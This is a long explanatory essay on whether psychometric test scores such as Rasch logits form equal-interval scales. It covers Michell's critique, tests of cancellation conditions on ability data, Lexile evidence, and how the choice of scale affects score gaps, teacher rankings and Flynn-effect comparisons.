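Test users have to decide whether to treat the Rasch model's units as equal. Under the model, raising someone's chance of success from 10% to 90% takes the same gain in ability, about 4.4 units, on a simple addition question as on a hard algebra question. Someone who measures learning by hours of study or teachers' effort may reasonably say that the algebra gain is larger.

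### Does a good fit show that ability is a quantity?

Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004) brought the dispute about IRT into the dispute over pathological science with *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*. They accepted Michell's charge against classical test theory, the older approach based on total scores. In that theory, a person's true score is the average they would get over endless independent repetitions of the same test. Nobody can carry out the repetitions, so no result could contradict the theory. Borsboom and Mellenbergh argued that IRT is different because researchers who use it hypothesize that a quantitative trait lies behind the answers, derive predictions from that hypothesis, and test them. Researchers regularly reject IRT models that fit badly.

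They conceded that these tests do not isolate the assumption of quantity. A typical model also assumes that only one trait affects the answers and that the response function has a particular shape, and some versions assume that ability is normally distributed. If the model fails, any of these assumptions could be false. But they said this is normal in science, citing the Quine–Duhem thesis that scientists can only test hypotheses in groups.

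Borsboom and Mellenbergh also denied that ability has to satisfy the cancellation conditions. They agreed with Michell that attributes exist independently of anyone's attempts to measure them. But if intelligence exists in this way, ability and difficulty need not combine by addition. Clever people might do worse than expected on one question because they think of a more complicated answer than the tester intended. The question would still give some information about intelligence, even though it broke the additive pattern. And since slopes can take any value, a set of questions with exactly equal slopes would be an extraordinary coincidence.

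Michell replied in the same issue. He said Duhem's point is that a test depends on what the researcher already accepts, so a psychometrician who was confident of the other assumptions could blame a model's failure on the assumption that the trait is a quantity. Michell looked for this in six textbooks, most of them on IRT. They suggest that a model may fail because there is more than one trait or because the questions differ in discrimination, but none suggests that the trait may not be a quantity.

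Michell also objected to how psychometricians achieve a good fit. They write questions informally, without a theory of the ability that predicts how each question should behave, and then discard the ones that fit badly. In his view, someone who tries hard enough can find questions to fit any model. Questions about a purely ordered attribute might fit too. In an earlier study, Michell wrote attitude statements whose meanings had only an order, and people's responses fitted a strict scaling model almost perfectly. Other researchers reported that tasks based on Jean Piaget's stages of child development, a theory without quantities, fitted the Rasch model.

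Michell has the stronger argument here. Borsboom and Mellenbergh show that data can contradict an IRT model, whereas they can't contradict classical test theory. But this test is weak if researchers never consider that a model might fail because ability isn't quantitative, and a purely ordinal attribute can also pass it. Borsboom and Mellenbergh also argue that ability need not be additive. If the cancellation conditions are optional, ability may still have real amounts, but researchers lose their main evidence about which differences are equal. Lord's argument shows that good fit alone cannot provide that evidence.

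### The shape of error

Michell's most original objection is about where the units come from. In one derivation of the Rasch model, a person's performance on each attempt is their ability plus a random error that follows a logistic distribution, and they succeed if the total is at least as high as the question's difficulty. A person whose ability is one unit above the difficulty fails only when the error takes away more than one unit, which happens on 27% of attempts. So a psychometrician who infers a distance of one unit from a 73% success rate is relying on an assumed shape for the errors. Michell objects that psychometricians derive the units they most want from the shape of the errors, which is what they know least about.

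The spacing between success rates depends on the shape of the error distribution. Logistic errors put rates of 12%, 27%, 50%, 73% and 88% one unit apart. With a skewed distribution, in which large lapses are more common than large strokes of luck, the steps between the same rates can be 0.48, 0.64, 0.79 and 0.90 units.

But questions of different difficulty can help show which shape is right. Dan and Eve have success rates of 12% and 27% on the hard question, and 73% and 88% on the easy one. The skewed distribution would put them 0.48 apart on the hard question and 0.90 apart on the easy one, but the gap between their abilities should be the same on both if the errors have the same shape on every question. Logistic errors put them one unit apart on both. Michell allows for this, saying that answers give more than an order if the cancellation conditions hold. His objection therefore applies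 to psychometricians who assume the shape without checking that ability and difficulty add.

### The error paradox

In 2008 Michell developed this objection into a paradox. Improving the conditions of a measurement should make the result more precise. But if testers removed every distraction, lapse and lucky guess, each person would solve every question up to their level of ability and none beyond it. This pattern, called a Guttman scale, only puts people and questions in order. Removing the error would therefore also remove the equal units that the Rasch model gave.

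For example, suppose three people have abilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 1.1, and the questions have difficulties of 0, 1 and 2. With the kind of error the Rasch model assumes, their chances of solving the first question are 62%, 71% and 75%, and the log-odds show that the gap between the first two people is twice the gap between the last two. Without error, all three solve the first question and only the third person solves the second, so the first two look identical. Adding questions with difficulties between 0.5 and 0.9 would separate them, but it still wouldn't show how far apart they are.

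Michell compares the Rasch model's equal units to planets that astronomers see around a star through a haze but that vanish when the haze clears. The astronomers would conclude that the haze had created the planets. The units likewise disappear when random error is removed from the responses, so Michell asks for independent evidence that they are real.

Chance variation can give information about distance. A balance that only tips left or right puts weights in order, even though the weights also have definite masses. If someone shakes the table slightly, the lighter of two weights will sometimes appear heavier, and the frequency of these mistakes shows how close the weights are. This method works only if the shaking is the same for every pair, and anyone can check the result by adding known weights to the pan. Nobody has such a check for ability. The Rasch paradox therefore doesn't show that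 ability lacks amounts, but it does show that Rasch units depend on how error behaves, so Michell's request for independent evidence is reasonable.

Psychometricians have disagreed over whether the Rasch paradox exists. Klaas Sijtsma denied it in 2012, and Michell (2014), in *The Rasch paradox, conjoint measurement, and psychometrics*, insisted that it is genuine. *Measurement and Mind* (2024) illustrates the paradox with simulated data. The article distinguishes the numbers that Rasch scaling produces from the mental attribute they are supposed to represent, and concludes that the numbers can have equal intervals while supporting only ordinal statements about the attribute.

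Stephen Humphry, another critic of current practice, proposed an alternative to the Rasch model in 2011. *The emperor's new measurement model* (2011), a reply in the same journal, argued that the alternative was interesting but untestable because it was not identified, meaning that different settings of the model predict the same data. Lord can stretch the scale for the same reason. By 2013, Humphry and Sijtsma both stressed that psychologists need better theories of the attributes themselves. Michell agreed, but he argued that conjoint tests, used together with IRT models, would also help. A theory could address the paradox directly if it predicted something that varies by degrees even without error, such as the time a person takes to solve a problem.

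### The model as a requirement

Many advocates of the Rasch model would deny that they discard questions to protect a hypothesis, because they see the model as a standard that data must meet before anyone may call the result a measurement. Bond (2003), in *Validity and assessment*, describes it as prescriptions for what scientific measurement would be like in the social sciences. Fisher (1991), in *Scientific Measurement*, compares it to Galileo's laws of motion, which hold exactly only in a vacuum without friction. Researchers start with the ideal and find out how closely the world approaches it. Linacre and Fisher, in *Harvey Goldstein's Objections to Rasch Measurement*, compare the model to grammar. They argue that nobody would try to communicate in writing under rules that allowed any mixture of languages and stray marks, so nobody should try to measure under a model that accepts any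 kind of data.

Fisher accuses Michell of demanding perfection. In a study of how serious people think various crimes are, Michell had expected clear differences even between crimes that people rate almost equally. By that standard, Fisher says, a ruler would fail whenever two objects were the same length. Fisher suggests accepting a measurement unless it clearly fails one of the criteria.

Discarding questions is defensible when the aim is to build an instrument. Thermometer makers had to be selective too. *Measurement and Mind* describes two thermometers that Daniel Fahrenheit made and the Dutch scientist Herman Boerhaave owned. One contained mercury and the other alcohol, and they disagreed because the liquids expand differently as they warm. Choosing the better liquid was sensible, but the choice needed support from a theory of heat. Ballou calls data from selected test questions "a selected,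 even massaged, slice of reality". Agreement among those questions shows that they are consistent with one another.

A test may also fail to meet the Rasch model's requirements. *Observations are Always Ordinal; Measurements, however, Must be Interval* presents the model as the necessary and sufficient means of turning counts into linear measures. The claim of sufficiency is too strong, because the formula will produce a number for each total score even when the answers violate the model. Ballou cites a 1998 report on Chicago schools that rescaled an achievement test with the Rasch model and claimed that this allowed direct comparison of gains by students who started at different levels. Whether it did depended on how well the students' answers fit the model.

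Andrew Kyngdon raised a more basic objection, that the Rasch model does not represent any real set of observed relations. In conjoint measurement, numbers represent relations that people can observe, such as one success rate being higher than another. Borsboom and Mellenbergh had already granted that the Rasch model's relations hold between expected results, which nobody can observe. In *The Rasch model and conjoint measurement theory from the perspective of psychometrics* (2008), Borsboom and Annemarie Zand Scholten agreed that fitting the model does not automatically produce a conjoint measurement, but argued that it could. They said whether it does depends on what counts as an observed relation, which remains an open philosophical question.

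Kyngdon's objection seems too strict, because physicists measure half-lives by counting atoms that decay at random, and they cannot observe the probability of decay any more directly than psychologists can observe the probability of a right answer. But physicists can collect many identical atoms, whereas psychologists have to rely on the model to decide which people are alike.

Embretson's position, that psychological attributes have "no natural metric" but logits are still useful, avoids many of these problems. The psychometrician Wendy Yen reached a similar conclusion in 1986, writing that "choosing the right scale is not an option". She argued that if a child learns the names of letters one day, their sounds another day and the meanings of words on a third, it makes no sense to say how many units apart these changes are. Test users can still choose the scale that suits their purpose. On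 this view, Lord's stretch is not a problem, because the logit scale is chosen for convenience, but equal gaps in logits are equal only in that they multiply the odds by the same factor.

### Keeping only the order

In 1971 the Dutch methodologist Robert Mokken developed models that assume less. They require the chance of answering a question correctly to rise with ability, but the curve relating the two can have any rising shape. In the stricter version, the curves for different questions must not cross, so the questions have the same order of difficulty for everyone. These assumptions can be tested. If one question is easier than another for weak students but harder for strong students, the stricter version fails, as does the Rasch model.

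A test that passes gives an order of people and an order of questions. Lord's stretch makes no difference, because it changes the shape of the functions but not which way they slope or whether they cross. The error paradox is no longer an objection either, because removing the error leaves an order, which is all the model is meant to provide. Michell thinks using these models is more honest than using the usual ones, and he notes that none of the textbooks he examined in 2004 mentions Mokken. But he says advocates of these models still tend to assume that the trait is a quantity and that the test merely fails to reveal its amounts.

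Ranking test-takers is enough for many purposes. Sijtsma and his co-authors point out in *Rejoinder to McNeish and Mislevy* (2024) that decisions based on tests often have only two options, such as pass and fail, or a few broad levels. But an ordinal scale can show a teacher which of two pupils improved more only if one of them started no higher and finished no lower than the other.

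## What happened when the conditions were tested on ability data?

Few researchers have checked whether the answers on a real test satisfy the cancellation conditions. Heene (2013), in *Additive conjoint measurement and the resistance toward falsifiability in psychology*, wrote that he had never seen a psychologist test whether an attribute was a quantity before fitting a model that assumes it is one. Most of the existing checks use a table in which each row is a group of people with the same total score, each column is a question, and each cell gives the proportion of the group that answered the question correctly.

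### Parolees and recruits

Perline and colleagues ran two such checks in 1979. One used the Danish recruits' answers to a 16-question subtest of an intelligence test. The other used non-ability data, the records of 490 people released from American prisons. Each person was scored on nine yes-or-no facts, such as having finished school or having no history of drug use, that the parole board used to predict who would complete parole.

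The test covered every possible three-by-three table of three score groups and three columns. Double cancellation requires that if two smaller advantages in ability each offset an increase in difficulty, the combined advantage offsets the combined increase. It therefore applies only to tables where the first two comparisons go in the same direction.

| | Parole records | Danish recruits |
|---|---|---|
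| People | 490 | 1,094 |
| Columns | 9 facts | 16 questions, pooled into 7 sets |
| Correlation between Rasch estimates and the most nearly additive ones | .997 | .990 |
| Departure from additivity left after the best rescaling (0% is perfect) | 27.1% | 9.5% |
| Tables that broke double cancellation, out of those it applied to | 690 of 2,916 (24%) | 625 of 5,586 (11%) |

The recruits' answers came closer to additivity than the parole records did on both measures, though a 1972 study of loudness had found violation rates of only 0.2% to 2.6%. The recruits' data also passed a check on units. If ability and easiness add, they share a unit, so the additive estimates of both should be the same multiple of the Rasch estimates. The multiples were .93 and .92 for the recruits but .86 and .72 for the parole records.

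The two correlations are almost the same, although one set of data violated double cancellation more than twice as often as the other. The recruits' correlation of .99 is therefore weak evidence that ability and difficulty combine additively. It shows that the logistic curve is close to the best additive rescaling, but the best one may still be poor. The Rasch model's overall fit statistic did not reveal the problem either. For the parole records, it indicated a fit that Perline and colleagues called "really too good", but a more specific check found that six of the nine items changed in difficulty between low and high scorers.

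Perline and colleagues left out the tables where the first two comparisons disagreed. Michell argued in 1988 that these tables should count as passes, because they cannot contradict the condition. Counted that way, 6% of the recruits' tables and 15% of the parole tables failed. If every order that keeps rows and columns consistent were equally likely, one table in seven, or about 14%, would fail. This comparison is rough, because the tables overlap and the parole records also broke independence, but it suggests that the parole records were no more additive than chance would produce. The recruits' answers were clearly more additive than chance.

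### Violations by chance

Perline and colleagues could not tell whether 11% was too many, because they had no way to separate real violations from sampling error. One table from the recruits' results shows the problem.

| | Questions 7–9 (hardest) | Questions 5–6 | Questions 3–4 (easiest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 right answers (49 recruits) | .01 | .06 | .48 |
| 4 right answers (112 recruits) | .04 | .11 | .84 |
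| 8 right answers (102 recruits) | .62 | .79 | .90 |

Recruits with four right answers did worse on questions 7–9 (.04) than recruits with three did on questions 5–6 (.06), so their lead in ability was smaller than the increase in difficulty between the two sets of questions. Recruits with eight right answers did worse on questions 5–6 (.79) than recruits with four did on questions 3–4 (.84), so their lead was also smaller than the increase in difficulty. If leads in ability and increases in difficulty add, recruits with eight right answers should do worse on questions 7–9 than recruits with three did on questions 3–4, but they did better (.62 against .48).

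The 14-point gap is probably not due to chance, but the violation also depends on the gap between .04 and .06. The .06 represents about six right answers out of 98, from 49 recruits answering two questions each. With only three right answers, the rate would have been .03, the first comparison would have reversed, and double cancellation would not have applied to the table.

In 2001 the statistician George Karabatsos proposed a Bayesian method for checking whether sampling error can explain a violation of the required order. A computer draws thousands of possible sets of true success rates that obey the order and are plausible given the number of right answers in each cell. Sampling error can explain the violation if the observed rates lie close to these sets. Karabatsos demonstrated the method by reanalysing part of the data from Perline and colleagues.

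### Domingue's test of equal intervals

The education researcher Ben Domingue improved the method in his dissertation, *Evaluating the Equal-Interval Hypothesis with Test Score Scales* (2012), and in a 2014 article with the same title. He objected that Karabatsos had imposed more restrictions than conjoint measurement requires. His version randomly samples 5,000 three-by-three tables from the full table of scores and questions. For each cell, it finds the range containing 95% of the rates the computer draws under the restrictions and counts a violation if the observed rate falls outside it. It then reports the percentage of checks that fail, with more weight on scores that many people obtained.

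Some checks fail even when ability and difficulty do add, so Domingue simulated baseline answers from the Rasch model, which is additive by definition. He used similar abilities and a similar number of questions to the real data, then compared the average violation rates in the simulated and real answers.

Domingue tried the method on simulated tests with 15,000 people and 45 questions. It behaved reasonably on data that met the cancellation conditions and could distinguish them from data that did not. It was sensitive to violations involving the questions, such as when one question is harder than another for weak students but easier for strong ones. He also found that fitting the Rasch model to some data that break its assumptions compresses the estimates at the lower end, so a one-unit gap between two weak students would represent a larger difference than the same gap between two strong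 ones.

The 2014 article applied the method to a reading test whose developers had designed it to support an equal-interval scale. In the dissertation, Domingue reported that an existing scale that seemed to satisfy the conditions under Karabatsos's method failed under his own. This is surprising, because extra restrictions should make a test harder to pass. One possible reason is the choice of tables, since Domingue found that drawing them at random from the whole data set was more stringent than using only neighbouring scores and questions. Because the two methods disagreed about the same scale, a pass under one method is not yet a secure result.

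### How many people a test needs

Most psychological studies have far fewer than 15,000 participants. In *Applying Bayesian checks of cancellation axioms for interval scaling in limited samples*, Student and Read (2025) noted that only Domingue's work had studied how his method performs, and tried it with 250 and 1,000 people. They also replaced his single baseline with a distribution. To build it, a researcher simulates many sets of answers from the Rasch model, with the same number of people and questions as the real test, and runs the checks on each. If the real test has more violations than almost all of the simulated ones, chance is a poor explanation for them.

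The procedure detected the departures from equal units fairly consistently with 1,000 people but often missed them with 250, probably because too few people had each score. A test of 20 questions has 21 possible scores, so 250 people spread evenly would leave about 12 at each score. A success rate of 70% among 12 people has a standard error of about 13 percentage points, which is enough to hide most violations. With 1,000 people, the standard error falls to about 7 points.

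Passing a check with a small sample is therefore weak evidence that the units are equal. The parole sample of 490 lies between the two sizes that Student and Read tried, as do many samples in psychology. With a very large sample, a check will detect departures too small to matter, so a failure should come with an estimate of how uneven the units are.

### Reading questions in a predicted order

Andrew Kyngdon's *Plausible measurement analogies to some psychometric models of test performance* (2010) reports one of the largest tests on ability data. By his account, he first submitted the article as pure theory, and a journal told him that applying conjoint measurement to real data posed "insurmountable" difficulties. He added an example to show that it could be done.

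Kyngdon applied Karabatsos's method to the answers of 9,909 fourth-grade pupils to reading questions, grouping the pupils by total score. He ordered the questions by the difficulty that the Lexile scale had predicted from the text, not by how many pupils had answered them correctly. The data failed the cancellation conditions in that order but passed when he rearranged the questions.

The pupils' answers were consistent with addition once the questions were in a suitable order, which supports the claim that reading ability and difficulty are quantities. But the Lexile theory had put some questions in the wrong order. Kyngdon wrote that it was premature to judge the theory from this example, because the data had not been collected to test it. He estimated that the theory's predictions for single questions had an error of 170 Lexiles. He concluded that the greatest obstacle to measuring cognitive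 abilities is the lack of theories about how people answer questions.

### Predicting difficulty before anyone answers

A theory that predicts difficulty well could provide evidence for equal units without a table of score groups. The main attempt is the Lexile programme, which predicts a text's difficulty from its sentence length and word rarity. Jack Stenner estimates that reading about 500,000 words raises a pupil's ability by 100 Lexiles, which should offset a 100-Lexile increase in text difficulty. He argues that such trade-offs would not hold along the whole scale if Lexiles only ranked pupils and texts.

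He made this case in an online exchange after Trendler (2011), in *Finally the breakthrough?*, asked whether Kyngdon's result had refuted Michell. Trendler proposed splitting the pupils into groups at random and checking whether each question had the same difficulty in every group. Stenner replied with results for 475 articles, each tested with at least 1,000 questions. The difficulties from two separate samples of readers correlated .996, with a standard error of 12 Lexiles. He said that a typical fourth-grader improves by 8 Lexiles a month, and that a text 12 Lexiles easier would raise a reader's success rate from 75% to 76.2%.

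The .996 correlation compares article difficulty across two samples of readers, so it shows that an article's difficulty is stable, not that the formula predicts it. Stenner's plot of predicted against observed difficulty showed a close but weaker relationship. Barrett, who also took part in the exchange, estimated that about 95% of the articles would lie within 100 Lexiles of the prediction and 75% within 50. By Stenner's figures, a reader expected to answer 75% of questions correctly would answer about 64% correctly on an article 100 Lexiles harder than predicted. On a single question 170 Lexiles harder than predicted, the reader's chance of answering correctly would be about 54%.

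The theory therefore predicts the difficulty of whole articles fairly well but that of single questions poorly. Stenner argues that a Lexile value describes the average of all the questions someone could write about a text, so individual questions can vary around it. This is reasonable for a test with many questions, but it doesn't explain why one question about an article is harder than another.

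Stenner also described a pupil who read 347 articles over 29 months and answered about 4,000 questions. A computer wrote the questions as the pupil read, and their difficulties came entirely from the theory. The pupil's monthly success rates stayed acceptably close to the predictions by Stenner's standard. He said his company had similar records for 1,800 students.

This evidence avoids a common weakness of Rasch scales, because the computer wrote the questions on the spot and nobody could discard those that fitted badly. But the program kept updating its estimate of the pupil's ability, and the estimate could have absorbed some of the error if Lexiles were not equal units. A stronger test would give the same readers, in the same week, texts across a wide range of difficulty, and check whether each 100 Lexiles changes the log-odds of success by the same amount.

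Barrett instead objected that the predictions hold only on average, while individual results scatter widely around them, and he doubted that this is enough to call reading ability a quantity. He wanted to know whether a reader who does worse than predicted on one occasion does so again on others. Random deviations may be ordinary measurement error, but if the same readers repeatedly do better or worse than predicted on the same kinds of text, a single number does not describe their ability.

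He also thought reading might be an unusually favourable case, because researchers can count its outcomes and control the difficulty of the material. He suggested working memory might be similar, but doubted that personality or motivation would be. General intelligence has no such formula. IQ batteries mix vocabulary, puzzles and number tasks, and no single set of features predicts the difficulty of all of them.

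Most of the evidence for Lexiles in this exchange came from Stenner, the chairman of the company that sells them. He said that the journals of the International Reading Association had barred him from publishing for almost a decade because of his financial interest, and had therefore published few studies of Lexiles. His financial interest makes independent replication more important, but it is no reason to dismiss his results.

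### What a pass or a failure shows

In 1993 the psychologists Stankov and Cregan gave people letter series to complete, varying how much each series demanded of working memory and how much time people had. The results satisfied the cancellation conditions, but the table was only three by three, and a table that small would usually pass by chance. The rows were also time limits rather than groups of people, so a pass would show that the effects of memory load and time pressure add together, but would give little evidence about differences in ability.

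Studies of attitudes have the same problem. Several that used six statements satisfied double cancellation, but random orders would have done so 59% of the time. When Kyngdon and Ben Richards used eight statements in 2007, the orders failed the test. Richards also found that some cases of triple cancellation hold automatically whenever double cancellation does, and that others contradict independence. Passing those cases adds no evidence, so counting the higher conditions a table satisfies can exaggerate its success.

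Double cancellation is also only one of the conditions that an additive table must meet. *On Bayesian Testing of Additive Conjoint Measurement Axioms Using Synthetic Likelihood* (Karabatsos, 2017) introduced a single test of the whole hierarchy of cancellation conditions that allows for sampling error, and illustrated it with a classic survey data set and simulations. Applying it to answers from a major intelligence test would be much stricter than any of the checks on reading or on the recruits.

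Because researchers group people by total score, the data pass some of the tests partly automatically. The proportions correct in each row must add up to that row's score, so a group with eight right answers does better on average than a group with four, whatever the questions measure. This makes a consistent order among the groups less surprising, but it does not guarantee double cancellation, as the recruits' table shows.

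If a test developer has already removed the questions that fitted the Rasch model badly, data that meet the conditions support equal units only for the remaining questions, because the removed ones may have measured the same ability. Checking the conditions on every question the developer wrote, before removing any, would give better evidence.

A failure is ambiguous too, since guessing, unequal discrimination or a mixture of skills could produce it even if ability is a quantity. Heene argues that psychologists who believe abilities are quantities should accept the firm prediction that test answers will satisfy the conditions once researchers control the sources of error. He says experiments would help more than increasingly sophisticated models. He also asks whether anyone has seen a researcher use such a model and admit in a paper that their hypothesis was false. Perline and colleagues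 came close with the parole records, and Domingue reported a scale that failed, so negative results do exist. But neither failure led to a programme of experiments to find out which explanation was right.

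## Which conclusions about people change with the choice of scale?

Nobody has yet shown that the points on an intelligence test are equal units. For many uses of test scores this doesn't matter, but for others it can change the conclusion. Squaring IQ scores, for instance, can reverse which of two pairs of people has the higher average. Taking square roots can do the same. Suppose the two people in group A score 1 and 9, and the two in group B score 4 and 5. Group A has the higher average, 5 against 4.5. After taking square roots, group A's scores are 1 and 3 and group B's are 2 and about 2.24, so group B has the higher average, 2.12 against 2.

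The averages can reverse because group A contains both the lowest and the highest scorer. For whole-number scores, a group's mean equals the sum, over every point on the scale, of the share of the group that reaches that point. Rescaling changes how much each point counts. All of group B but only half of group A reaches points 2, 3 and 4, while half of group A and none of group B reaches points 6 to 9. Taking square roots shrinks the upper points more than the lower ones, so group B's lead at the lower points outweighs group A's lead at the upper ones. If one group had at least as large a share as the other at every point, no order-preserving rescaling could make its average the lower one.

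### Gaps that grow on one scale and shrink on another

Even then, the choice of scale can change the size of a gap and whether it grows, though not its direction. Suppose the average kindergarten pupil answers 10 questions correctly in one group and 5 in another, and by third grade the averages are 30 and 20. The gap has doubled, from 5 questions to 10. On a natural logarithmic scale it has fallen from 0.69 to 0.41, because the leading group's average has gone from twice the other's to one and a half times the other's.

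A gap that changes with age is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on another. The same problem arises if a tutoring programme raises weak pupils from 10 to 20 and strong pupils from 30 to 45. The strong pupils gained more points, but the weak pupils gained proportionally more. A conclusion about which group gained more holds under rescaling only if the groups move in opposite directions or swap rank order.

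The economists Roland Fryer and Steven Levitt reported that the gap in test scores between Black and white children in American schools is small at the start of kindergarten and grows rapidly in the early school years. Bond and Lang (2013), in *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K–3*, rescaled the reading scores from two large surveys of American children without changing their order. Plausible rescalings reversed the growth of the gap in one survey and greatly reduced it in the other.

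If researchers assume only that test scores rank children correctly, the scores barely constrain the trend in the black-white gap. Bond and Lang (2013), in *The Black-White Education-Scaled Test-Score Gap in Grades K-7*, report that the scores are then consistent with a small gap that declines after kindergarten, and also with no gap at first and a significant one later. These two trends would have very different implications for school reform. Which scales are plausible is a matter of judgement, and good evidence for one scale could rule out the others, but that evidence would have to come from something other than the ranking of the children.

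### Joining tests for different ages

Claims about growth across several school years need a scale that covers all those years. Six-year-olds and sixteen-year-olds cannot usefully take the same test, so test developers use vertical scaling, which places tests for different ages on one scale. In a common design, neighbouring grades answer some of the same questions. The developer uses these shared questions to link grade 7 to grade 6, then grade 6 to grade 5, and so on until every grade is on the scale of a chosen base grade. Builders of AI capability indices join benchmarks of different difficulty in a similar way.

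The links do not determine the spacing. Tong and Kolen compare three methods of setting it, which give different pictures of how pupils develop.

| Method | What sets the spacing | Average growth in higher grades | Spread of scores within a grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thurstone | A normal curve fitted to each grade | Slows | Tends to grow |
| IRT | A model of the chance of a right answer | Slows | Irregular, or shrinks |
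| Hieronymus, as used for the Iowa Tests of Basic Skills | The developers' expectations about growth | Slows, by design | Grows, by design |

Whether school makes pupils more unequal in achievement depends partly on the test developer's choice of scaling method. Ballou gives figures for an American achievement test that its publisher first scaled with IRT in 1981. The standard deviation of scores fell from 85 in first grade to 55 in twelfth grade in reading, and from 158 to 20 in mathematical computation. Taken literally, these figures mean that first-graders differed in computation almost eight times as much as twelfth-graders.

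Some of this shrinkage could come from errors in linking the tests or from questions that are too hard or too easy for many pupils, so Ballou also looked at a computerised test that draws every pupil's questions from a single bank, which leaves no separate forms to link. The spread of reading scores stayed about the same, at 16.2 points in second grade and 15.3 in ninth, and the spread of mathematics scores grew from 11.8 to 17.4. Growth still slowed sharply, with the average reading score rising 14.7 points between second and third grade and 1.9 points between eighth and ninth.

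Pupils may really learn less each year as they get older. But the slowdown starts by fourth grade, so teenagers' loss of interest in school cannot explain all of it. Ballou suspects that IRT compresses the top of the scale compared with what people ordinarily mean by achievement. He asked 108 staff and graduate students at his university's school of education about two pupils, one who could answer two of seven easy mathematics questions and another who could answer two of seven hard ones. He asked which pupil would have to learn more mathematics to answer all seven. Under the Rasch model, which the test's developers used, the amounts are equal. Only 15 people gave that answer, while 47 chose the pupil with the hard questions, 13 chose the other pupil, and 33 said nobody could tell. The survey was informal, and some respondents were thinking of the time each pupil would need. But it shows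 that many people who use test scores do not mean by "more mathematics" what the scale measures.

Ballou then rescaled the mathematics scores of 98,760 pupils in a Southern state so that the median pupil gained about the same amount every year from second to eighth grade. The new scale ranks the pupils in the same order as the original and departs only modestly from a linear conversion of it. For each scale, he calculated how much a pupil has to gain in a year to stay at the 10th percentile and how much to stay at the 90th. The table gives the gain at the 90th percentile as a multiple of the gain at the 10th.

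| Grades | Original scale | Bent scale |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3 | 0.95 | 7.90 |
| 3 to 4 | 1.34 | 3.95 |
| 5 to 6 | 2.24 | 4.91 |
| 7 to 8 | 1.13 | 2.35 |

Between second and third grade, strong pupils gained slightly less than weak ones on the original scale but almost eight times as much on the other scale. A gentle bend in the conversion between the scales can have such a large effect because a year's gain covers only a short stretch of the scale. The converted gain depends on how steep the conversion is over that stretch, and a curve that looks almost straight overall can be much flatter at one end than at the other.

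### Ranking teachers

Schools have judged teachers by value-added assessment, which estimates a teacher's contribution by comparing pupils' scores with the scores predicted from their earlier results. If strong pupils' gains come out small on the chosen scale, teachers with many strong pupils will look ineffective.

Ballou compared the usual method with one that uses only order. The ordinal method pairs each of a teacher's pupils with each pupil elsewhere in the district and counts who scored higher:

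d = (wins − losses) / number of pairs

This number, called Somers' d, does not change when someone rescales the scores. In the example at the start of this section, the member of group A who scored 9 beats both members of group B and the one who scored 1 loses to both, so d is 0 with or without taking square roots. To allow for earlier achievement, Ballou compared only pupils from the same tenth of the previous year's results, then averaged across the tenths. The usual method instead used a regression to predict fifth-grade scores from fourth-grade scores and estimated how far each teacher's pupils departed from the prediction.

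The data covered 237 fifth-grade mathematics teachers in a large Southern district. One teacher's rank differed by 229 places between the methods, and for a tenth of the teachers the difference was at least 45 places. If the district had rewarded the 59 teachers in the top quarter, 47 would have received the reward under either method, 12 only under the regression, and 12 others only under the ordinal method. Three teachers were in the top quarter under one method and the bottom quarter under the other.

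Some of this disagreement has causes other than the scale. The regression measures pupils' average gain, while Somers' d depends on how many pupils came out ahead, so a teacher who helps two pupils a great deal and the rest very little will do better on the regression. The ordinal method is also less sensitive to noise in the scores. Under it, 86 teachers differed significantly from the average, compared with 64 under the regression. A cleaner test would run the same regression on the original scale and on the bent one, but the state's data did not identify the pupils' teachers. Ballou's result still means that a district cannot assume the choice is harmless.

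Some researchers try to avoid the problem by grouping pupils with similar earlier scores and dividing each pupil's gain by the group's average gain. Ballou objects that this declares the adjusted gains equal without showing that they are. Percentiles would be even less sensitive to rescaling, but nobody thinks they have equal units.

### Gains between generations

Researchers usually put the Flynn effect at about three IQ points per decade. Giangrande, Womack and colleagues (2026), in *To g or Not to g?*, found this rate among 1,187 twins from Louisville, Kentucky, who were tested between the ages of 7 and 15. The study ran from 1957 to 1999 and used three successive versions of Wechsler's intelligence test for children. Among children who took the same version, those born a decade later scored about three points higher. Scores also fell, as expected, when the study switched to a version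 with newer norms.

Part of this finding depends only on the order of scores. Three points are a fifth of a standard deviation, so if both generations' scores follow bell curves with the same spread, the average child outscores about 58% of children born ten years earlier. That remains true under any rescaling that preserves the order. An interval scale is needed to claim that intelligence rose by the same amount each decade, or that low scorers gained as much as high scorers.

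Even with equal units, scores from different generations may not be comparable. James Flynn reported in 1987 that Dutch men tested by the army in 1982 averaged 20 IQ points more than those tested in 1952. By 1982 norms, the average conscript of 1952 would have had an IQ of about 80. Either the earlier generation was much less intelligent, or the same score did not reflect the same ability in both years.

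Psychometricians approach this question through measurement invariance, the condition that people with the same trait level have the same chances on every question, whatever group they belong to. In symbols,

P(X = x | θ, g) = P(X = x | θ)

for every result x, trait level θ and group g. Here the groups are generations, but the condition matters just as much when someone gives a machine a test written for people. Researchers often check it with a factor model, which treats a person's score on a subtest as

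X = τ + λθ + ε

The loading λ is the number of points that each unit of the trait adds. The intercept τ is the score expected from someone whose trait level is zero, and ε covers everything else. If the loadings are the same in both generations, the difference between their average scores is

(τ₂ − τ₁) + λ(θ̄₂ − θ̄₁)

where θ̄ is a generation's average trait level. A subtest score can therefore rise because the trait rose or because the intercept did, for example if children had learned a trick for that kind of puzzle. Wicherts and Dolan (2010), in *Measurement invariance in confirmatory factor analysis*, correct a widespread belief that equal loadings are enough to establish invariance. The intercepts have to be equal too.

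Researchers can test this by comparing several subtests. If three subtests have loadings of 1, 2 and 3, a one-unit rise in the trait should raise their average scores by 1, 2 and 3 points. If the scores rise by 4, 2 and 3 points instead, something other than the trait has added three points to the first subtest. This comparison cannot detect a rise in intercepts that is exactly proportional to the loadings, because it would look just like a rise in the trait.

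In *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?* (2004), Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues applied this approach to five intelligence tests. They used new data on three Dutch tests, including a Wechsler adult test covering gains from 1967 to 1999, and reanalysed results from two earlier studies. They concluded that invariance between generations was "untenable". Some but not all subtests showed uniform bias, meaning that one generation's advantage was the same at every trait level. The abilities behind the tests may still have risen, but the total gain doesn't measure how much, because part of it came from something else.

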